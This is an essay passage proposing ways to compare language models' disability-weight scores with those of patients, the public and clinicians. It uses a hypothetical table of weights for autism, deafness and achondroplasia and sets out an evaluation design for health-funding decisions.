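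This can be done on a large scale. For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, 1,200 adults each valued ten health states in 2023, nearly all by video call. Anxiety, depression and trouble with usual activities affected the values more than they had in a British study from the 1990s. A model that learned mostly from older research might therefore repeat values that the public no longer holds.

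Suppose the averages came out like this, with every number a disability weight:

| Condition | Patients | Public | Clinicians | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism without intellectual disability | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Deafness from birth | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Achondroplasia | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The model, clinicians, public and patients all put the conditions in the same order, so the rank correlations that Every Cure emphasises would be perfect for every group. But the model's weights differ from the clinicians' by 0.01 on average, from the public's by about 0.05 and from the patients' by about 0.11. For 10,000 people born deaf, the model's weights give 1,600 DALYs a year and the patients' give 400. That difference could easily move deafness past a condition whose weight everyone agrees on.

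Researchers should question each model in several ways. They could first prompt it without a role to see which group its scores match by default, then prompt it in the role of a doctor to see how much the prompt matters. They could also ask it to predict what people with each condition would say, which tests whether it can represent views that differ from its default scores. Finally, they could show it the patients' real answers and see how far its scores change. If a model matches clinicians by default but predicts patients' answers well, a developer could fix much of the problem by asking it for those predictions instead.

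The descriptions and human answers would have to be new, because the published disability weights are probably in the models' training data and the models could repeat them. Each patient group would need enough people to show how much its members disagree. The four evaluators in *DisaBench* were too few for that.

If the models matched clinicians, a funder could still use their scores, but it should label them as clinicians' weights rather than neutral ones. If they matched patients, deaf activists might be pleased, but the funder would have to check whether some patients find the condition unbearable despite the average. If the models differed widely, choosing one would itself be a value judgement. The interviews would be expensive, but researchers would need them only every few years. Running the models costs very little, so Every Cure could rerun the comparison each time it switched models.
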